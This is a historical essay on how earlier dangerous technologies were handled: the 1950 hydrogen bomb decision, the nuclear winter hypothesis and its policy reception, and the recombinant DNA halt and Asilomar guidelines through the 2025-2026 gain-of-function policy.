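Fermi and Rabi condemned the weapon even more strongly, calling it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they wanted to link American restraint to a pledge by other countries. Fermi explained in 1954 that "one should try to outlaw the thing before it was born" (testimony in Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). No calculation could show that a design worked, so a country would have to test its bomb, and other countries could probably detect the test from outside. Policing the pledge would therefore not require inspectors on Soviet territory, which had been the main obstacle in 1946.

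Edward Teller had given Fermi the opposing argument in October 1945. He wrote that if a hydrogen bomb was possible, scientists could delay it by a few years at most, and that international control would be more stable if negotiators knew the full extent of what they had to control. By late 1949 the military chiefs, two of the five atomic energy commissioners and Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, wanted to develop the hydrogen bomb. They argued that an American promise not to build it would not bind Stalin, and that he could use a monopoly of the weapon for blackmail even if he never exploded one in war. Some also argued that killing a city's people with one hydrogen bomb was morally no different from killing them with several atomic bombs.

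On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. He had asked his advisers whether the Soviet Union could build one, and when they said yes, he considered the matter settled.

The United States tested its first hydrogen device on 1 November 1952. It exploded with a force of about 10 megatons but was far too heavy to drop from an aircraft. The Soviet Union tested a smaller thermonuclear bomb on 12 August 1953. That design got most of its energy from fission, and its yield could not be increased without limit. On 22 November 1955, the Soviet Union tested a bomb whose design did not have this limit.

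### Whether the United States missed a chance

Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, came to think that events had shown the committee's advice to be basically correct, as he argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. McGeorge Bundy, later President Kennedy's national security adviser, regretted that nobody had tried to negotiate a ban on testing. In 1952 he had been secretary to a State Department panel that favoured seeking such a ban before the first American test.

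The dates support York's view that waiting would have been fairly safe. Suppose that the United States had stopped work in January 1950 and resumed only after detecting the Soviet test of August 1953. The first American test actually came 33 months after Truman's decision. At the same pace, a programme restarted in August 1953 would have reached a test in May 1956, six months after the Soviet Union's full hydrogen bomb. This estimate assumes that American designers would have made their main breakthrough, which came in 1951, as quickly after the restart. In the meantime, the United States would have had fission bombs of up to 500 kilotons, more than thirty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

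Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet bombs, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness and pressed on. He had been working on the hydrogen bomb since 1948, well before Truman's decision. Sakharov later became a dissident and had no reason to make Stalin look worse than he was, although he could only guess at what the leadership would have done. His judgement also applies less to the period after Stalin died in March 1953.

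York and Sakharov could both be right. The Soviet government would probably have refused a pledge or broken it, but the United States could have found that out at little risk, because it would have kept its atomic bombs and could have watched for a test. The offer was worth making even with a small chance of success. American restraint without a Soviet pledge would probably have brought a delay of a few years at most.

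### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty added

Where these attempts failed, people had foreseen the danger. Bohr warned Roosevelt of an arms race a year before the first bomb existed, but the Americans still had no way to inspect Soviet factories without also finding targets there. Fermi and Rabi came close to solving this inspection problem for the hydrogen bomb, but their proposal failed because Truman's advisers did not trust Stalin to keep a promise and thought the United States would be safer with the weapon.

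The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970, required much less of the great powers. Five countries kept their weapons and promised to negotiate about disarmament. The other members agreed not to acquire any and to let international inspectors check their civilian nuclear plants. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports the view that the treaty became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other and both saw an advantage in stopping the spread. On this view, their shared interest came partly from the arsenals that Bohr had hoped to prevent.

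The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been a partial success. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade, but half a century after the treaty took effect there were nine. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty did not stop the Soviet and American arsenals from growing into the 1980s.

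## Nuclear winter, a danger found after deployment

The United States and the Soviet Union had close to 50,000 nuclear warheads between them by 1983, the year scientists first calculated how far the smoke from a nuclear war might cool the Earth. The calculation grew out of work by two atmospheric chemists, Paul Crutzen in West Germany and John Birks in Colorado. In 1982 they estimated how much sunlight the smoke would block if a war set fire to a million square kilometres of forest. They wrote that the noon light reaching the ground would fall by at least half, and possibly to less than a hundredth of normal. They suspected that burning cities and oil stores would produce even more smoke, but left that calculation to others.

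Five American scientists took up the question. Richard Turco had studied the effects of nuclear weapons for years, and Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and the astronomer Carl Sagan had experience with volcanic eruptions and Martian dust storms. Sagan (1983) wrote in *Nuclear Winter*, an article for a popular magazine, that their method had correctly reproduced the slight cooling after large eruptions. Turco coined the phrase "nuclear winter", according to Physics Today's *Atmospheric calculations suggest a nuclear winter*. The group published *Nuclear winter* in the journal Science in December 1983, and the paper is still called TTAPS, after its authors' initials. In many scenarios for wars of several thousand megatons, it predicted that light would fall to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C.

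### From burning cities to failed harvests

The TTAPS group's main example was a war of 5,000 megatons, with a fifth of the explosive power directed at cities and industry. They estimated the smoke by multiplying the area burned, the fuel per square metre, the share of that fuel that turns into smoke, and the share of the smoke that rain does not wash out at once. *Nuclear winter*, Levi and Rothman's 1985 review for Physics Today, gives the figures. In city centres, 12,000 square kilometres burned, with 100 kilograms of fuel per square metre. About 2.3 per cent of the fuel became smoke and rain removed half of that, which left 14 million tonnes. Outer city areas added 115 million tonnes and forests 81 million, for a total of 210 million.

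The effect of the smoke depends on how high it rises. Rain clears smoke from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which starts about 13 kilometres up at these latitudes, has no rain, and small particles can stay there for more than a year. The TTAPS group expected most of the smoke to start out below the stratosphere. In later models, sunlight heated the black smoke and lifted part of it into the stratosphere. In one simulation of a July war, this heating left ten times as much smoke in the air after three weeks.

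Soot absorbs sunlight but lets most of the Earth's heat escape to space, so it cools the surface, the reverse of the greenhouse effect. Levi and Rothman illustrated this with a deliberately crude model of a planet whose surface is at 30°C without smoke. A thick layer of smoke above the greenhouse gases cools the surface to −39°C. The same layer below them cools it only to 9°C, because the gases still trap some heat.

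The TTAPS group calculated that the 5,000-megaton war would cool land by about 30°C within three weeks. Their model was a single column of air over a planet without oceans or winds. They estimated that oceans would reduce the cooling by about 30 per cent in the middle of continents and 70 per cent on the coasts.

Crops would fail well before temperatures fell that far. Sagan (1983) reported in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* that a cooling of 12 to 15°C would end wheat and maize production in the United States, and that a cooling of one degree would nearly end wheat growing in Canada. The 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia cooled the world by a degree or less, and 1816 became known in Europe and North America as the year without a summer.

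Nuclear tests had not revealed this danger. Countries exploded hundreds of megatons in the atmosphere before the test ban of 1963, but they spread the tests over many years and held them in deserts, on tundra and on coral atolls, where there was little to burn. The tests therefore could not show that a nuclear war, in which far more would burn, would leave the climate unaffected.

### Where the threshold comes from

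How much sunlight gets through a layer of smoke depends on the smoke's optical depth, *τ*, which is the mass of smoke above each square metre multiplied by how strongly each gram absorbs light. Sunlight from directly overhead falls to *e*^(−*τ*) of its original strength. Spread evenly over the Northern Hemisphere, 210 million tonnes of smoke comes to about 0.8 grams per square metre. With the group's absorption figure of 2 square metres per gram, the optical depth is about 1.6, and 20 per cent of overhead sunlight reaches the ground. When the sun is 60 degrees from overhead, its light crosses twice as much smoke and only about 4 per cent gets through.

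| Optical depth | Smoke over the Northern Hemisphere (million tonnes) | Overhead sunlight that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 38 | 74% |
| 1 | 130 | 37% |
| 3 | 380 | 5% |

Most of the darkening happens as the smoke increases from about 38 to 380 million tonnes. Beyond that, more smoke makes little difference because hardly any light is left to block. Sagan put the threshold for severe effects within this range, at about 100 million tonnes. A model at the Livermore weapons laboratory gave this some support. It produced cooling of 30 to 35°C beneath the smoke from burning cities, but with a tenth as much smoke, only a few places cooled, and by only a few degrees. Steady growth in arsenals could therefore have abruptly changed the consequences of using them.

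Sagan translated the threshold into 500 to 2,000 warheads, a much less certain figure. The evidence for so low a number included a hypothetical attack on city centres with 1,000 small warheads, totalling 100 megatons, which cooled the land about as sharply as the 5,000-megaton war. Levi and Rothman pointed out that the TTAPS group had changed its assumptions about fuel and smoke for this case, which raised the amount of smoke nearly tenfold. Under the original assumptions, the attack would have produced only about 13 million tonnes of smoke.

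### Starving the attacker and the bystander

Before 1983, people who studied nuclear war usually thought it might kill several hundred million people. If smoke had only doubled that number, both sides' incentives would have stayed much the same, and a government might still have hoped to survive by destroying its enemy's missiles in a surprise attack. But Sagan estimated that a convincing first strike would take between 2,200 and 4,500 warheads. That was above his threshold for nuclear winter, so the attacker's own population would starve even if the victim never fired back.

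People in countries that took no part in the war would starve too. Sagan named India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia as countries that could collapse without being bombed. He also thought human extinction was possible, and argued that it would be about a million times worse than a war that killed hundreds of millions. He reasoned that some 500 trillion more people would live if humanity instead survived another ten million years with a steady population. The climate scientist Alan Robock, who has led much of the later research, considers extinction unlikely because people in Australia and New Zealand would have a better chance of surviving. Baum (2015), in *The Risk of Nuclear Winter*, replied that too little research exists to rule it out.

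Sagan wanted to cut the world's arsenals by more than 90 per cent, so that no accident, miscalculation or mad leader could cause a nuclear winter. He considered less drastic remedies and found them wanting:

- The superpowers could promise not to aim at cities, but a missile crew could change the targets an hour after the inspectors left.
- Small, accurate warheads that burrow into the ground would start few fires. They would also be ideal for a surprise attack, so building them might provoke one.
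- Even optimistic experts expected a missile defence to let through 5 to 30 per cent of warheads. Five per cent of the 18,000 strategic warheads then in existence was 900, enough to reach the threshold.

He also saw that the threshold could tempt a country with a small arsenal to build 500 to 2,000 warheads in order to be taken seriously.

### Forty years of argument about smoke

The smoke estimate was the weakest part of the hypothesis because it was the product of several uncertain numbers. If five such numbers could each be half or double the best guess, their product could be anywhere from one thirty-second of the best guess to 32 times as large. Levi and Rothman did this calculation with the TTAPS figures and got a range of 4 to 318 million tonnes. The smallest amount of smoke might have no noticeable effect or even warm the ground slightly, while the largest might let through less than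 1 per cent of overhead sunlight.

Models that included oceans and winds generally produced less cooling than the single-column model. Thompson and Schneider gave the best-known milder assessment in *Nuclear winter reappraised* (1986), and people began to speak of a "nuclear autumn". In *Climate and Smoke* (1990), Turco, Toon and the three other original scientists replied that the corrections had largely cancelled out and that the predicted effects had changed little. They were defending their own work, but autumn temperatures in July would still be a disaster for farmers. By Sagan's figures, American wheat would not survive even half the cooling that the TTAPS group had first calculated.

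Interest in nuclear winter faded after the Cold War and returned in 2007, when Robock, Toon and others applied climate models developed to study global warming. In these models the smoke rises higher and stays up for a decade or more. *Winter-Safe Deterrence* (Baum, 2015) collects the main results.

| War | Smoke (million tonnes) | Fall in temperature |
|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 Hiroshima-sized weapons | 5 | 1.25°C |
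| United States and Russia, about 1,200 weapons | 50 | 4°C |
| United States and Russia, about 4,000 weapons | 150 | 8°C |

These results weaken the idea of a threshold below which nuclear war is safe for bystanders. The smallest war in the table produces a thirtieth of the smoke of the largest but about a sixth of the cooling. Judging by the absorption figures from the 1980s, 5 million tonnes of smoke spread over the whole globe would block only about 2 to 5 per cent of overhead sunlight. But the dimming would last for years, and in crop models for China and the United States, harvests fall by 10 to 40 per cent.

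The most widely cited estimates of the resulting famine come from a 2022 study by Lili Xia, Robock and others. The study concluded that a regional war could affect more than two billion people, and a war between the United States and Russia up to five billion, according to Malhotra and Jaworek's *Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict* (2023). These figures depend on how governments and markets would respond, and Baum considers research on that question frighteningly scarce. They also depend on the smoke reaching the stratosphere.

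Scientists at Los Alamos dispute this last point. In 2018 they modelled a war between India and Pakistan and found that far less soot would reach the stratosphere than Robock and Toon had assumed. The two groups disagreed about how much fuel a bombed city contains and what kind of smoke it gives off. Hardly anyone disputes that the climate would cool severely if large amounts of soot reached the stratosphere.

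### The National Academies decline to give a number

In June 2025 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published a new review that Congress had ordered, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. It describes four possible wars, using 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. Even the largest is much smaller than the TTAPS war, which involved 10,400 explosions. The committee assumed that each country would use half its stockpile and keep the rest to defend itself against other countries.

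The committee ran no models of its own and did not say how any of the four wars would affect the climate. It explained that uncertainty grows at every step from the choice of targets to the effects on society. Scientists understand the climate fairly well, but they know much less about what would burn in a modern city, how much soot the fires would produce and how much of it rain would remove. They know least about how people would behave. The National Academies recommended a coordinated programme in which research groups run the same cases through different models and compare the results.

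The committee could have given a range, as Levi and Rothman did with much poorer data, though it had good reason not to give a single figure. A government deciding how hard to work to prevent a war of 150 warheads would want to know whether widespread famine is likely or only conceivable. Some of the missing evidence would also cost little to collect compared with the weapons. Toon pointed out in CISAC's announcement of a Stanford lecture, *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), that nobody has measured the smoke from burning buildings and that, as of October 2026, no federal agency had set up a research programme.

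The United Nations has appointed its own scientific panel for its first study of the subject since 1988. The panel should report in 2027. China was the only nuclear-armed country to vote for the study, and the United States abstained. The panel's work is still under way, according to *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a collection of papers published in November by Pugwash, an international scientists' organisation.

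### Whether employers explain the disagreement

In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, the historian Andrew Ross (2025) thinks the two camps reflect where people work. He observes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have played it down. If a first strike would starve the country that launched it, that weakens the case for weapons suited to a first strike and for the laboratories' budgets. Ross also complains that the weapons scientists, who have far more money and computing power, do not collaborate with the civilian ones.

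The pattern has important exceptions. Livermore's own researchers checked the TTAPS work in 1984 and, as Malhotra and Jaworek report, "qualitatively confirmed the conclusions". Two of the critics, Thompson and Schneider, worked at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, a civilian institution. A sceptical blog post, *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), quotes two more from outside the laboratories. George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called nuclear winter "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public" he could remember, and the climatologist Kerry Emanuel said the subject had become notorious for its lack of scientific integrity.

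Civilian scientists had their own motives. Sagan and his colleagues hoped to influence disarmament talks, and they announced their results at a large public conference two months before the paper appeared. Ross accepts that neither side was politically neutral and that many of the uncertainties are real. An employer's interests are a reason to check a result more carefully, but finding out how much soot a burning city produces would require the measurements that Toon says are missing.

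### What governments did with the hypothesis

The Reagan administration concluded that nuclear winter did not require a change in policy. In a report to Congress in March 1985, the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, said that the possibility of nuclear winter only strengthened the need to prevent nuclear war, which American policy already aimed to do through deterrence. He added that the president's plan for a missile defence remained sound. The White House science adviser called the report "mostly mush". Congress asked for a better one, and the Pentagon gave much the same answer a year later.

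Some analysts took the danger more seriously in private. J. J. Gertler of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the military, wrote in 1985 that allies might stop believing the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend them, since the smoke would harm Americans too. He recommended keeping nuclear weapons away from cities and forests, relying more on small or conventional weapons, and telling commanders how each detonation would probably affect the United States before they gave orders. Malhotra and Jaworek found no evidence that long-term effects like these have ever influenced American plans for using nuclear weapons.

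Later in 1985 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Blast and fallout were enough to justify that statement without nuclear winter. Gorbachev later named nuclear winter as one of his reasons for wanting to reverse the arms race, and it may well have strengthened his decision. Ross thinks he took it far more seriously than Reagan's government did. But the reductions that followed were not designed to prevent a nuclear winter. In 2015 the world still had about 16,000 warheads, at least eight times Sagan's threshold.

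Doctrine changed little, partly because the hypothesis suited the existing views of both sides of the nuclear debate. Supporters of deterrence could say that a worse war would be better deterred, and supporters of disarmament could say that the weapons were more dangerous than people had thought. A government that relies on the threat of nuclear war also has a strong reason not to admit that carrying out the threat would starve its own people. The Pentagon treated scientific uncertainty as grounds for leaving its policy alone, an argument that the Rio Declaration later rejected for environmental threats.

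The hypothesis had more influence on countries without nuclear weapons, because it gave them a direct stake in other countries' wars. Their concern about humanitarian consequences, including the effects on the climate, helped produce the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which the UN adopted in 2017. No nuclear-armed state has joined it.

Baum has looked for a compromise that nuclear powers might accept, which he calls winter-safe deterrence. Countries would keep enough military force to deter an attack without risking a catastrophic nuclear winter. Because nobody knows how well people would cope with a smaller war, he sets a cautious limit of about 50 Hiroshima-sized weapons for the whole world, though further research might raise it. Other weapons would have to provide the rest of the deterrence. He finds the most promising candidates to be neutron bombs exploded at altitude,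 nuclear explosions that disable electrical equipment, and biological weapons that do not spread from person to person, such as anthrax.

Baum admits that he paid little attention to politics. This matters for the last suggestion, because an anthrax arsenal would violate the Biological Weapons Convention. The limit itself is easier to defend. Baum argues that a cautious world would have started with a small arsenal and enlarged it only as research showed that this was safe, whereas governments built the large arsenals first.

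### Whether anyone could have known in time

Much of the necessary evidence was available by 1945. Historians of climate knew about the year without a summer. The firestorm that Allied bombers started in Hamburg in 1943 had sent smoke about 13 kilometres up, and black, sooty rain had fallen on Hiroshima. In 1950 smoke from forest fires in western Canada crossed the continent and lowered the temperature in Washington by several degrees, and a meteorologist described the episode in print that December. From then on, a physicist could have worked out by hand how dark the sky would become, using the area burned, the fuel it held and the smoke that fuel would produce. Nobody could yet have modelled the climate's response or known how long the soot would stay up, but the calculation would have been alarming enough to justify further research.

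The best time to ask about nuclear winter was between 1950 and 1953. In 1945 the United States had only a few bombs, so the danger was still hypothetical. Sagan estimated that the American arsenal passed the threshold for nuclear winter in about 1953 and the Soviet arsenal in about 1966. A warning in 1960 would therefore have come after deployment, but it could still have limited the Soviet build-up and most of the later growth on both sides.

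Robert Ayres at the Hudson Institute in 1965 and E. S. Batten at RAND in 1966 suggested that smoke from a nuclear war might severely affect the climate. Nobody made a numerical estimate until 1982. No official had the job of finding out whether the effect mattered, and Pentagon experts later admitted with chagrin that they had never considered how burning cities could lead to global cooling.

An earlier warning would probably not have prevented deployment. In 1950 the prospect of a Soviet hydrogen bomb outweighed the scientific advisers' warning about global radioactivity. A calculation about smoke would have been more speculative than that warning, and the government might well have kept it secret, as it did the report on igniting the atmosphere.

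The warning might have had more effect on the number of weapons and their targets. Deterrence did not require tens of thousands of warheads. Sagan noted that officials in the 1950s and 1960s had said publicly that about a thousand were enough to destroy either superpower. In 1953 the United States could have stayed below the threshold by building fewer bombs, but by 1983 the two superpowers would have had to dismantle more than nine-tenths of their warheads to get below it.

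## Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

Scientists were much quicker to raise the alarm about recombinant DNA than about nuclear winter. They first reported joining DNA from different species in 1972. Two years later, when few groups could do it, leading researchers asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments.

The technique uses plasmids, small loops of DNA that many bacteria carry in addition to their chromosome. A researcher splices a gene from another species into a plasmid and returns it to a bacterium, which copies the gene each time it divides. Bernard Talbot, who worked at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, explains in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983) that the foreign DNA is usually less than a thousandth of the total, so the result is not an even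 mix of the two species. But researchers could now copy a gene in quantity to study it and make bacteria manufacture its protein. Within about ten years, bacteria were producing insulin and growth hormone.

The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, a species that commonly lives in the human gut and swaps DNA with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. If a laboratory bacterium carrying a gene for a toxin or antibiotic resistance escaped, the gene might spread to these other bacteria. A bacterium carrying DNA from a tumour virus might cause cancer, although nobody had seen either of these things happen.

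### From a warning to a halt

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, abandoned a plan to put DNA from a tumour virus into *E. coli* in about 1972 because of the possible danger. In 1973 he helped to organise a meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Some participants thought caution was already too burdensome. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Francis Black of Yale argued that safety measures would reduce the number of grants and delay the control of cancer, so researchers ought to accept some risk.

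That June, scientists at a conference in New Hampshire learned that they could now combine the DNA of bacteria and animal viruses. They voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences and to publish the letter. The academy asked Berg for advice. Meanwhile, other researchers were asking for plasmids, and some planned the experiment that Berg had abandoned. "I was really shocked," he recalled in Time's *Doomsday*.

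In July 1974 *Science* and *Nature* published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, now known as the Berg letter. In it, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The eleven signatories urged only caution about inserting other animal DNA into bacteria. They admitted that they were responding to "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that worthwhile research would suffer.

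The signatories asked researchers to maintain the halt until somebody had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. They also asked NIH to set up a committee to oversee the necessary research and write guidelines, and called for scientists from all over the world to meet early the next year. They had no power to enforce any of this. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone observed the halt.

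### Matching containment to risk

About 150 people from 15 countries met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975, with journalists watching. They had to find a way to study the dangers of the new organisms without first exposing people to them. Philippe Kourilsky, a participant quoted in *Trust in Science*, described the benefits and hazards as "locked up in concentric circles of ignorance".

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most of the work resume with containment matched to the estimated risk. Containment would be strict at first and change as knowledge improved. It included physical barriers such as airlocks and filters, but the organisers expected more from biological barriers, meaning bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside a laboratory. They thought these could make experiments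 safer by many orders of magnitude.

| Estimated risk | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Moving genes between bacteria that already exchange them in nature |
| Low | Access for laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that throws up fine droplets | Inserting frog DNA into bacteria |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened bacteria | Inserting monkey DNA into bacteria |
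| High | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria | Making a highly virulent human pathogen resistant to more antibiotics |
| Too high for existing containment | Nobody does the experiment | Using DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, or genes for toxins |

For example, the scheme required stricter precautions for monkey DNA than for frog DNA. Both might contain unknown viruses, but those in the DNA of warm-blooded animals, especially primates, seemed more likely to infect people. A researcher inserting random pieces of monkey DNA into bacteria therefore needed a moderate-risk laboratory and a strain shown to grow poorly outside it. For frog DNA, a low-risk laboratory and the safest bacteria then available were enough. Once the researcher had purified a piece of monkey DNA, knew what it did and judged it harmless, she could move it to a low-risk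 laboratory.

The NIH committee met for the first time the day after the conference ended, and NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, and added a ban on deliberately releasing the new organisms into the environment. Physical containment had four levels, from P1, an ordinary hospital laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through gloves fixed to airtight cabinets. Biological containment had three levels. EK1 was a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* called K-12, EK2 was a weakened version that had passed laboratory tests, and EK3 was a weakened version that had also passed tests in animals. NIH specified a physical and a biological containment level for every permitted experiment with *E. coli*, so that one barrier could make up for a failure of the other.

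A system could qualify as EK2 only if the inserted gene would survive outside the laboratory in no more than one bacterium in 100 million. Singer (1977) wrote in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* that a laboratory accident might involve a few hundred or thousand bacteria. If 1,000 escaped, the chance that the gene would survive in any of them would be at most about one in 100,000. But a ten-litre culture can hold some ten trillion bacteria, and if they all escaped, the gene could survive in 100,000 of them. The risk therefore depended on the size of an experiment as well as its contents, and NIH generally limited cultures that made harmful products to ten litres.

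### How the rules loosened

In June 1977 experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review what was known about K-12. They agreed that it was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. In December 1978 NIH lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted those it considered least hazardous.

NIH also let anyone propose further changes to the guidelines. The public could comment on each proposal, and the committee debated it at an open meeting. NIH revised the guidelines about every three months for the next few years, mostly to relax them. Talbot reports that by 1983 thousands of laboratories had produced millions of copies of recombinant DNA without any demonstrated harm.

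This evidence was good for K-12 but did not extend to everything the Berg letter had covered. NIH adopted its formal plan for research on the risks only in 1979, after the first major relaxation of the guidelines, so that relaxation relied heavily on expert judgement about one well-studied bacterium. The clean record also came from experiments that the guidelines allowed, done under the precautions they required, so it cannot show that the prohibited experiments would have been harmless.

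The guidelines are still in force, with many amendments. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace them with a single policy for all biohazards, including natural pathogens, and to cut the paperwork for low-risk research.

### Whether the precautions were justified

Since none of the feared harms appeared, critics have called the episode an overreaction. James Watson, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, soon regretted signing the Berg letter. The criticism applies more to the 1976 guidelines than to the halt. In 1974 nobody knew whether the fears were justified, and most kinds of experiment could resume after seven months. The halt also gave researchers a reason to develop weakened bacteria, which they might not have done otherwise. The 1976 guidelines required work with K-12, an apparently harmless strain, to be done under expensive containment for another two and a half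 years. Even Singer mentioned in her summary of the guidelines that K-12 does not usually establish itself in the human bowel.

Another criticism is that scientists regulated themselves to keep legislators out. They did write most of the rules, and all fourteen members of the original NIH committee were scientists. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and heard more than 100 witnesses, but no bill reached a vote of the full House or Senate. The guidelines therefore bound only institutions that received federal money, while private companies could choose whether to follow them.

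However, the scientists themselves had drawn politicians' attention to the subject by publishing their fears. A committee of federal agencies also asked for a law to cover private industry, but the bills failed, partly because their supporters disagreed about what such a law should contain. NIH later brought outsiders onto its own committee. From 1978, at least six of the committee's 25 voting members had to know about matters such as law, public attitudes or the environment.

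The best evidence that the scientists' rules were not self-serving comes from Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 the city council called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It appointed a review board whose members, including a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, knew nothing about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. People with no stake in the research had reached nearly the same answer as the scientists, which also suggests that the scientists had little to fear from public involvement.

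On balance, the halt was a good example of a reversible precaution. It was easy to reverse partly because the people most burdened by it also ran the process. They had a strong incentive to look for evidence that would let them return to work, which kept the halt from becoming permanent through neglect. If the danger had been real but slow to appear, the same incentive might have led them to relax the rules too early.

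### What the meeting left aside

*A Controversy On Tape* recalls that people were also asking whether it was ethical to move genes between species and whether the new methods would lead to the genetic engineering of humans. The 1973 meeting at Asilomar had touched on such questions, but the statement from the 1975 conference covers only accidental harm. This narrow agenda probably made agreement possible, since people who disagreed about redesigning humans could still agree on safety measures such as airlocks.

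The statement does not deal with weapons either. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the Biological Weapons Convention took effect only a month after the conference. States had negotiated the convention, while individual scientists had organised Asilomar. The scientists' safeguards, such as weakened bacteria and filtered air, offered no protection against a government that wanted a dangerous organism. The Soviet Union, a founding member of the convention, was then building up a weapons programme that violated it.

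In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for the conference's fiftieth anniversary. This time the agenda included biological weapons, artificial intelligence and the release of engineered organisms into the environment. The participants issued a collection of separate appeals, which they called entreaties, rather than a common set of rules like that of 1975.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

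In 1975 the participants set aside work with highly dangerous pathogens because it was too risky for the containment they had. Research of this kind later posed the hardest test of their approach. In 2011 scientists announced that they had made a bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. Researchers in the field then voluntarily stopped such work for about a year, as their predecessors had done in 1974. Soon after they resumed, the US government issued new rules, which Yandell describes in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

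The dispute continued, and in October 2014 the White House stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza and two coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, more harmful or contagious. The pause did not cover Ebola, as Reardon (2014) reported. Two expert bodies were supposed to finish advising within about a year, but the pause lasted until December 2017. From then on, the health department reviewed proposals that might create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen before funding them. The Covid-19 pandemic renewed the argument, partly because the United States had funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan. In May 2024 the White House extended special review to more experiments, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

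President Trump ordered these rules replaced in May 2025. His executive order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new and more harmful properties. The Chinese news site Huxiu (2026), in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, reports that 40 projects were still suspended in September 2026. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment.

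The United States Government (2026) published the new policy in July, more than fourteen months after the order. It defines dangerous gain-of-function research by seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it to resist vaccines or drugs, or recreating an extinct one. The research must also be able to seriously harm society. The definition also covers creating mirror bacteria. Federal agencies may not fund this research. If a project might fall under the definition, an independent body must first confirm that it does not. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The ban does not cover privately funded work, and extending it to that work would require a new law.

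Under the policy, a project needs the special review only if experts consider one of these outcomes more than a remote possibility. This is a plausibility threshold of the kind discussed earlier, and it is difficult to apply. The policy contains a flat prohibition, but the government says in a footnote that officials should weigh possible medical benefits against the harm. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, said that officials could make the policy anything from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

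The suspended projects must wait until agencies have issued detailed guidance and set up the review body, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The document gives two deadlines for the guidance, mid-November 2026 and mid-January 2027.

### Why the first halt was easier to end

| Halt | Who imposed it | What would end it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
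| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Scientists in the field | Better knowledge of the hazards, or adequate containment | Seven months for most experiments |
| Bird flu, 2012 | Scientists in the field | Time for discussion and new rules | About a year |
| Influenza, SARS and MERS, 2014 | The White House, through funding | Expert advice and a new review system | Just over three years |
| Gain-of-function research, 2025 | The president, through funding | Official guidance and a review body, with a lasting ban on the most dangerous work | Since May 2025 |

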